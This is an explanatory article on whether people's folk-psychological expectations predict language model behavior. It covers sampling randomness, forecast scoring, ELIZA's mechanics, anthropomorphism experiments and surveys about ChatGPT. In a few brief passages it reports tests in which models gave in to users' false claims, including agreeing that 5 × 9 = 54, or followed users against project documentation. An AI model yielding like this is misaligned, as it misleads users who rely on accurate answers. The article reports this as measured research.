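# How accurately people predict language model behavior with folk psychology

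## What is being predicted and how accuracy is measured

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behavior by beliefs, desires, abilities and character. For example, someone might predict that a colleague will take the early train because she wants a seat and believes the later train is full. Many people now use folk psychology on language models too, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They expect a chatbot that solved a hard problem to solve an easy one, or a chatbot with a kind manner to give kind advice. Researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy have begun to compare such expectations with what the models do. To make the comparison, they have to decide what is being predicted about a model and what counts as a correct prediction.

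### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. A setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

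$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software always picks the top token, which should make the output fully repeatable, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically".

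The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (internal numbers, often billions of them) until it predicts well what comes next in a vast collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. After pretraining alone, a model continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and with rewards for good answers, so that it responds as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes that assistant as one of many characters, or personas, that the model learned to produce in pretraining. Nobody writes down rules at either stage that would let a user look up the model's next answer.

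### Why the target is often a rate

Since the software draws tokens at random, one prompt can lead to different answers, and an early difference can change the rest of the text. In practice, answers can still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Thinking Machines traced the variation to server traffic. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This can create tiny rounding differences that change which token is chosen. When the engineers kept the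 order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts matched.

Wording changes answers much more than rounding does. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked two OpenAI models a set of difficult test questions, repeating each question 100 times per wording. Replacing "Please" with "I order you to" changed the share of correct answers on some questions by as much as 60 percentage points, in either direction, but barely changed the average over all questions. The software a model runs in also affects its behavior. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands, with users who insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction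 in three of six replies in one program and in all six in another.

A forecast such as "it will refuse" is therefore incomplete. It needs to specify the model, version, settings and prompt wording, and is most naturally stated as a proportion. When Parikh asked 44 models to pick a word, four times each, "serendipity" made up 41% of the answers. Predicting "serendipity" every time is probably the best single guess, but it would be wrong for most answers, while a forecast that "serendipity" will come up about 41% of the time would be right.

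Researchers can only estimate such a rate by giving the model the same request repeatedly. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time, the standard error of the estimate is about 20 percentage points after five tries and under 5 after 100. With only five tries, luck alone could make a forecast of 50% look excellent or poor.

More capable models still succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and scored their consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five give 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

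### Predicting from reasons, from design and from the record

Philosophers also call folk psychology "commonsense psychology" or "belief-desire psychology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists "the intentional stance" as another name, but this term, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, has a narrower meaning. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways someone playing chess against a computer might try to predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player would trace electrical states through the machine, which is hopeless in practice, though possible in principle. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks, but the best chess programs were already too complex for this in 1971. The player can still use the intentional stance, which means treating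 the computer as having certain information and goals, working out the most rational move given both, and predicting that move.

Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". The forecaster may be wrong about the program's goals or information. There may be no single best move, or the forecaster may not play well enough to find it. The program may also have a flaw, which the forecaster cannot foresee by assuming that the program is rational. Dennett still recommended the stance because it worked often enough when no other method was manageable.

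Similarly, the behavior of language models is often too complex to predict from what researchers understand of the weights and internal activity, according to *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). The two remaining practical alternatives to folk psychology are to reason from what is publicly known about a model's design, especially its training, and to look at how it or similar models behaved before.

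In one scene from Parikh's tests, a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and turns contemptuous when the model disagrees. Someone using the intentional stance might predict that the model will hold its ground because it knows the right product and aims to be truthful, while someone else using the same stance might predict that it will give in because it aims to please. The prediction depends on the goal, which the forecaster has to supply. A forecaster who reasons from design might recall that people who rate answers in post-training can favor agreeable ones, and so expect some giving in, but couldn't say how often. A forecaster could instead use the record of past tests, in which models released since mid-2025 gave in 23% of the time across this and similar scenes. But a record covers only situations close to those already tested, and people constantly ask language models for new things. Much of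 folk psychology's appeal is that it yields a forecast for any situation a person can describe.

Ordinary folk psychology also assumes more than Dennett's stance does. When Dennett imagined predicting alien creatures, he attributed rationality, perception and action to them, but no "peculiarly human inclinations". Anthropomorphism, in the sense of applying expectations about humans to something non-human, adds the assumption that a model will tire, take offense, or make mistakes where people do. A forecast can therefore fail because the model does not act rationally on any steady goal, or because the forecaster assumed a human trait that the model lacks. A test that detects one of these errors may miss the other.

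### Minds, attributions and predictions

Accuracy here means how closely people's forecasts of a language model's behavior match what the model does. Comparing the two can show whether attributing a mind to the model helps people predict it. Even if it does help, that would not establish that the model is something like a person. Whether the model has a mind is a question for philosophy and the science of consciousness, and whether people attribute one to it can be answered by a survey.

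Whether a system has beliefs and desires, whether people think it does, and whether ascribing them predicts its behavior are separate questions. A chess player may be certain that the computer has no inner life and still beat it by asking what it "wants". A user may sincerely believe that a chatbot is fond of them and mispredict every reply. Dennett noted that in his own definition he was claiming only that one can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that they really have any. Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a similar approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They measure how well ascribing beliefs predicts a system's actions, and leave aside whether predicting them well enough would mean that the system has beliefs, as some philosophers hold.

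### Scoring a forecaster

The simplest score is the share of forecasts that came true, but it means little without a baseline. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, a forecaster who predicts "correct" every time, without reading the questions, also scores 90%. A forecaster shows skill only by scoring higher than a simple rule like this one.

When forecasts are probabilities, researchers can ask more of them. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen: of the cases to which a forecaster gives 80%, about 80% should come true. Expected calibration error measures the shortfall. One sorts the $N$ forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast $\bar c_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases $n_b$ in the bin:

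$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b \rvert$$

The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, since errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

AUROC ignores the size of the probabilities and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case where the event happened above one where it did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Brier score responds to both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared distance between the forecast $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

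$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0.25. If a model's answers vary from run to run, no forecaster can expect to score zero. For an event that happens 70% of the time, even someone who knows the exact rate scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A forecaster reads ten questions and gives the probability that a model will answer each one correctly. The model gets four right.

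| Forecast | Number of questions | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 85% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 0 |

There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a question the model got right with one it got wrong. The forecaster gave the higher probability to the right one in 23 of them (the exception pairs a right answer forecast at 85% with a wrong one at 90%), so AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96, which is close to perfect. Calibration can be measured by putting the five forecasts above 80% in one bin and the five at 60% in another. In the upper bin the average forecast is 92% and the model was correct 80% of the time, a gap of 12 points. In the lower bin the gap is 60 points. Expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.36, which is very bad. The Brier score is 0.264. A forecaster who knew only that the model gets 40% of such questions right could have said 40% every time and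 gotten a better (lower) score of 0.24.

The forecaster can tell which questions are hard for the model but badly overestimates how often it will be right. Experience could correct this overestimate. Replacing the high forecasts with 80% and the 60% forecasts with 5% would lower the Brier score on these ten questions to about 0.08, although testing whether the correction holds would require new questions. The person who always says 40% has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so their forecasts don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

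The same split appears in real data. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence after each task, and found that calibration was noticeably better in recent models. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the ability to tell successes from failures had not improved, and in some of the newest models it was worse. They subtract calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so higher is better in their results. The models were forecasting their own success, but the calculations are the same when a person makes the forecasts.

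### What an old study can still show

An accuracy score depends on both how people form their predictions and how the model behaves. A new model release can change the score even if people reason exactly as before.

The same expectation can be accurate for early models and wrong for later ones. Parikh asked models to endorse one of two defensible options, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with "right?" at the end. Adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 percentage points in early GPT models but lowered it by 28 in late ones. In Claude models, the effect went from +7 to −32 points. People who expected chatbots to agree with leading questions would have been mildly correct about the early models and plainly wrong about the late ones. Similarly, Hagendorff and colleagues report that GPT-3 showed some of the reasoning biases found in people and that several studies found these largely gone in later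 models. Someone who expected human-like errors would have predicted GPT-3's behavior well and later models' behavior poorly.

Updating a model can also make some of its behavior worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini Flash Lite at judging whether documents were relevant to a search. The newer version was better overall, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly.

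Providers sometimes update models without changing their names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a probable case. Its researchers questioned Anthropic's Sonnet 5 daily through the chat interface. On six days in September 2026, the model gave a different date for the end of its training data, wrote longer comments, and rated proposed reforms lower. The researchers concluded that a different model or configuration was probably running under the same name. Users could have noticed such a change only by asking the model about itself.

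A study from 2023 can still be good evidence about which cues people relied on, how confident they were, and how much seeing one answer changed what they expected of the next. Its accuracy figure, however, applies only to the models of 2023. Researchers who kept the individual forecasts and prompts can run the same prompts on a current model and check whether the old forecasts fit it. That would still not show how people predict today, because some will have changed their expectations after using newer models.

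## Why people attribute minds to machines, from ELIZA to ChatGPT

People used folk psychology on machines long before language models existed. Drivers complain that the car doesn't want to start, and in the 1960s some people who typed to ELIZA, a very simple program, felt that it understood them. Psychologists call this mind attribution, which means treating something as having mental states, whether or not it has them. Since the 1940s they have learned a good deal about what causes it, but they have paid much less attention to whether it leads people to correct predictions.

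### From moving shapes to talking boxes

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published the classic experiment in 1944 as *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. They made a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, nearly always people, who fought, chased each other and hid. They told a second group to treat the shapes as persons, and almost everyone in that group described the large triangle as aggressive.

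The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film had no faces and made no sound, so their movements relative to each other must have been enough to prompt the students' descriptions. Those descriptions were reasonable, because the film was drawn to look like a fight, and "the big one is chasing the small one" is a good summary of it. The written descriptions also don't show that any of the students believed a triangle could be angry.

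People also see purpose where there is none. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which randomly moving shapes seemed to chase one another if they pointed in a particular direction. A popular explanation is that humans may have evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking the wind in the grass for a lion was far less dangerous than mistaking a lion for the wind.

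People are also more likely to perceive a mind when they expect to find one. Reinecke and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which Andersen and colleagues asked participants to look for other beings in a forest that contained none. The researchers told participants that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%, and made the forest either clear or misty. Participants reported more beings in the mist, but their expectations had a larger effect. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He once told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A question like that encourages agreement, and the answer can then strengthen the belief that prompted the question.

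Conversation is an especially strong cue that something has a mind. In one experiment that Reinecke and colleagues review, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which "answered" in varying beeps. When the box later turned left or right, the infants looked in the same direction, as they do with people but not with ordinary objects. Reinecke and colleagues think a chatbot's fluent language is likely to have a similar effect on adults, but they have no new data of their own.

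### When people anthropomorphize

Almost everyone sometimes treats some objects as having minds. *On Seeing Human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism to explain why this tendency varies.

The first factor, elicited agent knowledge, is what people already know about minds. They know most about their own mind and those of other humans, so they draw on this knowledge first when they try to make sense of something unfamiliar. They may then correct for the differences they know about, if they make the effort. People apply this knowledge more readily to things that look, move or talk like a person. At the extreme, someone expects the machine to choose what they would choose. The theory implies that people should anthropomorphize a thing less as they learn how it works.

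The second factor is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and control one's surroundings. Someone who badly wants to predict a thing but can't may explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. Participants anthropomorphized a machine more when it seemed less predictable, or when the researchers gave them a stronger incentive to master its behavior. In the last study, anthropomorphizing something made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. That study measured how predictable the thing seemed, which can increase without people getting any better at predicting it.

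The third factor, sociality motivation, is the desire for company. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonelier people attributed more human-like mental states to gadgets such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner.

The second and third factors have little to do with how the machine works, which matters for forecasts. Two people looking at the same chatbot may attribute different minds to it because one of them is lonelier or more puzzled. The first factor can make forecasts better or worse, depending on whether the machine resembles a person in the respect being forecast.

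### Experience and agency

A person can think that a machine plans without thinking that it feels. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied such combinations in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), using an online survey that received more than 2,000 responses. Respondents compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each comparison was on one of 18 mental capacities, such as the ability to feel pain.

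The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters, and found two groups. The first, which they called experience, includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The second, agency, includes self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents gave the baby much experience and little agency, and God the reverse. They gave Kismet some agency and hardly any experience.

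People may judge minds on more than two dimensions. In *Rethinking People's Conceptions of Mental Life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) asked people to rate characters directly on a longer list of capacities and found that the capacities fell into three groups, roughly bodily sensations, social emotions, and perception and thought. Both studies still found that people do not place minds on a single scale from none to full.

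The two kinds of attribution lead to different predictions. Someone who credits a chatbot with agency will expect it to solve problems and keep track of a plan, while someone who credits it with experience may expect it to resent an insult or remember a kindness. Either person could be right about one of these predictions and wrong about the other.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, in the mid-1960s. Users typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program produced its replies, hoping that readers would then stop finding them marvelous.

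ELIZA works from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum's sample conversation includes the sentence "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother," which the published script turns into a reply as follows.

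1. **Keyword ranking.** ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word. It finds three keywords: "perhaps" and "I", with rank 0, and "my", with rank 2. The highest rank wins, so the rules for "my" will apply. During the scan ELIZA also swaps first and second person, which gives "perhaps you could learn to get along with your mother".
2. **Decomposition.** The first pattern under "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0). A zero stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY for any word that the script labels as a family member. The sentence fits, and ELIZA cuts it into five parts: "perhaps you could learn to get along with", "your", nothing, "mother", and nothing.
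3. **Reassembly.** This pattern has four replies attached, and ELIZA uses them in turn. The first is "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY".

This reply contains nothing from the user's sentence, but the next one does. The user types "My mother takes care of me", which fits the same pattern, with "takes care of you" as the fifth part. The second reply on the list is "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY" followed by the fifth part, so ELIZA prints "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU". When the user types "My father", ELIZA prints the third reply, "YOUR FATHER". When she later mentions that her father is afraid of everybody, it prints the fourth, "WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR FATHER". ELIZA has gone through a list of four replies in order, but the conversation reads as if a therapist were gradually exploring the user's family.

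When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA either gives a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON" or responds "more spectacularly", as Weizenbaum put it, by using a reply it stored earlier. It stores these replies whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, making a second reply from that sentence and saving it. Early in the sample conversation, the user types that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and ELIZA takes out the oldest stored reply and asks whether that has "ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Any other word missing from the script could have triggered this question, even though it looks like a sudden insight connecting her father, bullies and the boyfriend.

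ELIZA applies its rules regardless of what the words between the keywords mean. In the sample conversation, the user types that she needs some help, and ELIZA responds with a question about what it would mean to her if she got some help. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) restored the original program on an emulated 1960s computer and typed "i want a pony". It replied "WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT A PONY".

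### Predicting ELIZA's replies

Anyone with ELIZA's script can use Dennett's design stance to predict most of its replies word for word. A user without the script has to rely on something else, such as the assumption that ELIZA understands and remembers what it is told. Suppose this user types "My name is Anna" and then "What is my name" (the computer would have taken a question mark as a command to delete the line). On that assumption, ELIZA should answer "Anna". But "name" has rank 15 in the script and outranks both "my" and "what", so ELIZA answers the first sentence with "I AM NOT INTERESTED IN NAMES" and the second with the next reply on the list, "I'VE TOLD YOU BEFORE, I DON'T CARE ABOUT NAMES - PLEASE CONTINUE".

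A plainer case is "I am not sad". The script swaps the pronouns to get "you are not sad", then looks for "you are", followed by any number of words and one of four unhappy words. The sentence fits because the rule ignores the words in between, including "not". The first reply attached to the pattern is "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SAD". A user who assumed the script understood English would not have predicted this reply.

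Users might still not have noticed their mistake. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, who defends it by crediting the listener with background knowledge and insight. Even the rude reply about names could pass for a therapist's attempt to steer Anna back to her problems. He expected people to give up their picture of the listener only when the excuses they made for it became too strained.

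This makes conversation a poor test of prediction. Users seldom predict a reply before reading it, and afterwards they can find a reason why almost any reply makes sense. Someone who expected ELIZA to turn their words back on them as a question would often have been right, because Weizenbaum wrote the script to reply that way. Knowing the role ELIZA played helps predict the form of its replies, but not how it would respond to a user who typed "I am not sad".

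### What Weizenbaum documented and what others added

Douglas Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect in 1995 as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols produced by computers. The usual evidence is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary. Berry and Ciston (2024) compared Weizenbaum's accounts of it. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and asked him to leave the room. He told much the same story in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and concluded that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

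Later writers added to the story. In a version by Richard Wallace, reproduced on a page at Seton Hill University, the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the records of her conversations. His 1967 and 1976 accounts do not include this. The 1976 book describes people who accused him of spying when he proposed to record everyone's conversations, and Wallace's version may combine the two episodes. Other writers identify the secretary with the unhappy "young lady" of the published conversation, though Weizenbaum never did. Berry and Ciston also found that he had edited that conversation. In a printout from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father at the point where, in the 1966 version, she says she needs help. They suspect that he assembled the published conversation from several.

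ELIZA could produce the replies in the 1966 conversation. Lane and colleagues typed in the conversation and got nearly the same replies, with two exceptions that they traced to features missing from the surviving version of the code. They also found that entering a number, as in "you are 999 today", crashes this version. Few people who remember ELIZA ever used the original, however. A near-copy written in the programming language Lisp spread through universities, and a short BASIC version, published in a magazine in 1977, spread among owners of home computers.

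Even the documented story is weak evidence of delusion. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and a person may want privacy when she types about her life without believing that the machine understands it. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper does report that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but it does not report how many there were, what they had been told or how he tried to convince them.

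Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines, and that its fame as a chatbot obscured this purpose. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed telling subjects that they were communicating with a machine and then asking what the conversation led them to believe about it. He also proposed making the program gradually worse to see when people stopped finding it credible. An outline in his archive describes further experiments on people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment. According to Shrager, Weizenbaum never ran any of them.

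### Being polite to a computer

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford began running controlled experiments in the 1990s. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, Steuer and Tauber, 1994) tested whether findings from social psychology about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people. One such finding, about politeness, is that people rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. Participants took a lesson from a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Afterwards they rated its performance, either on the same machine or on a different one.

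Participants rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating. They were experienced computer users, and the machine communicated only in text. Yet when the researchers asked, participants denied that they would be polite to a computer. The researchers also found evidence against the idea that participants were being polite to the programmer. Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people apply social rules out of habit, because a cue such as language triggers the rule before they consider whether the rule makes sense.

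In another experiment from the group, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) gave computer tutors a recorded male or female voice. Participants rated the female-voiced computer as the better teacher about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as the better teacher about computers. They applied a stereotype about people to a machine whose voice revealed nothing about its abilities.

In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with today's desktop computers and found no effect (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"). Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to new kinds of technology and stop as they get used to them. If so, people could also stop responding socially to chatbots. But chatbots produce many more human cues than a 1990s tutoring program did, and the replication did not test a chatbot. The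 original effect may also have been smaller than it looked.

*The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents even while acknowledging that the agents have none. They do this most consistently when the agents use language and respond to what people do. Asking users whether a chatbot has a mind may therefore miss expectations that still affect how they treat it.

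### Surveys about ChatGPT

In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024). Respondents rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly has none) to 100 (clearly has some), and also rated it on other mental states. One third chose 1 for conscious experience. The other two thirds thought that tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness", according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). People who reported using such tools more often gave higher ratings.

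News reports went further. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans". But the two-thirds figure counts everyone who chose a number above 1. The average rating was about 26 out of 100, and a respondent who picks 5 is probably allowing for a remote possibility. When Anthis and colleagues asked a national sample in the same year whether any existing AI was sentient, one in five US adults said yes (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2025).

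In July and August 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 US adults the same question for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). This time 43% chose 1, and the median rating was 6. The researchers suspect that the two samples differed, so the change may not mean that Americans had become more skeptical. Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. They saw ChatGPT as more able to think than to feel, much as Gray and colleagues' respondents had seen the robot Kismet.

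The link with frequency of use is less clear than the first survey suggested. In the 2024 sample, people who more often used social AI, such as the companion services Replika and Character.AI, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, but there was no such link for use of chatbots like ChatGPT. This would fit the idea that people who want company attribute more mind, though the study did not measure loneliness. Use could also cause attribution. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers raised people's ratings of its mental capacities. Familiarity with a chatbot doesn't seem to reduce attribution in either case. That need not contradict the three-factor theory, since a person can chat with a model every day without learning how it works.

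What a chatbot writes about itself also affects whether people think it has a mind. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026), an earlier survey found that readers of language-model dialogue based their judgments of consciousness less on how much the model seemed to know than on whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion. The same cue raised the rating for some readers and lowered it for others. Developers can train a model to write "I might be wrong" or "I feel" more or less often, which could change how conscious it seems without much change in what it can do.

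### Trust is not a forecast

Colombatto and colleagues also examined whether people who attribute more mind to ChatGPT rely on it more. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate it was.

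Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who credited it with a greater capacity for experience took it slightly less often, perhaps because they considered an emotional adviser less reliable on facts. The data were about 50 times more likely if attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had no correlation with taking its advice than if the correlation was positive. However, participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported trusting its advice more in general, so a study that only asked about trust would have reached the opposite conclusion about consciousness.

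The experiment cannot show whether people were right to rely more on an adviser they thought was intelligent, so this result does not establish a success for folk psychology. The adviser disagreed with participants on 39% of questions, and they switched on 58% of those, or between a fifth and a quarter of all questions. Their accuracy barely moved, from 62.7% to 63.1%, so the switches must have been right only about half the time. This is expected, because the advisers were people no better at the quiz than the participants. The real ChatGPT might have given much better answers, and then relying on it heavily would have made participants more accurate.

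The accuracy of the advice had no detectable effect on how much of it people took or on how intelligent they thought ChatGPT was, even among those who rated its intelligence after the quiz. But the published procedure includes no feedback on which country was larger, so participants had little chance to find out how good the advice was, and the quiz does not show whether people would revise their view of a model's mind after seeing it fail.

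How much people trust a chatbot can also differ from how well they predict it. A person may trust its medical advice without knowing which treatment it will recommend, while another may distrust it because they can predict that it will agree with whatever they suggest. To learn whether people who attribute more mind to a model predict it better, researchers would have to measure both the attribution and the accuracy of each person's predictions. None of the experiments and surveys described so far did this. Heider and Simmel collected descriptions, Gray and colleagues collected comparisons, and Nass and colleagues collected ratings. An experiment that removed an AI's human-like presentation and compared people's predictions of its performance comes closer, because it changed a cause of attribution and measured predictions.

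The missing measurement also matters to philosophers. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) sets out an argument for attributing mental states to language models. It holds that people can predict what ChatGPT will say by thinking of it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals, and that the best explanation for this success is that something like human psychology is at work in the model. The argument follows a famous one by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defended the reality of human beliefs and desires by pointing to how well commonsense psychology predicts people. Fodor could call that success "beyond rational dispute", but similar success with chatbots still has to be established. Some of it may also have a simpler explanation. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and advertise them as such, so a user who has heard this can predict a helpful answer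 without attributing any beliefs to the chatbot.

If a study found that people who attribute more of a mind to a language model also predict its behavior better, experience with the model could explain the result. In the 2023 survey, frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, and they have also seen more of its answers, so they might predict it well from memory alone. Researchers could separate the effects of experience and attribution by comparing people with similar experience, or by randomly assigning people to think of the same model as a person or as a program before they predict its behavior.

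## Predicting which tasks a model will get right

People often have to guess whether a model can do a task they have never seen it do, and they usually infer this from the few other things they have watched it do. They judge other people the same way. Someone who sees a new colleague fix a difficult bug will trust her with a simple one. This works for colleagues because most people find roughly the same tasks hard. It works for a language model only if those tasks are also hard for the model.

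### How people infer ability

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe this kind of inference with a simple mathematical model, which they call the Ability Model. A person has a single level of ability in a subject, $\theta$, and each task has a difficulty, $\delta$. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Psychologists use models of this kind, under the name item response theory, to score standardized tests. A common version is

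$$p(\theta,\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

so a person whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it.

Failing an easy task suggests low ability, and succeeding at a hard one suggests high ability. Succeeding at an easy task or failing a hard one reveals little, because most people would do the same.

Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at math. Strong students solve 95% of easy problems, 75% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones. Weak students solve 75%, 25% and 10%. Before seeing any of the student's work, an observer should give her a 50% chance of solving a medium problem. If she then solves a hard problem, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is strong:

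$$\frac{0.5\times 0.50}{0.5\times 0.50+0.5\times 0.10}=0.83$$

Her chance of solving a medium problem is now 0.83 × 75% + 0.17 × 25%, or 67%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| What the observer sees | Probability that she is strong | Forecast for a medium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Success on an easy problem | 56% | 53% |
| Success on a hard problem | 83% | 67% |
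| Failure on an easy problem | 17% | 33% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 36% | 43% |

To reason this way about an AI, the observer also has to know which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people fill this gap with what they know about human difficulty. If a task has difficulty $\delta^H$ for humans and $\delta^A$ for the AI, people act as if its difficulty for the AI were

$$\tilde\delta^A=\lambda\,\delta^H+(1-\lambda)\,\delta^A$$

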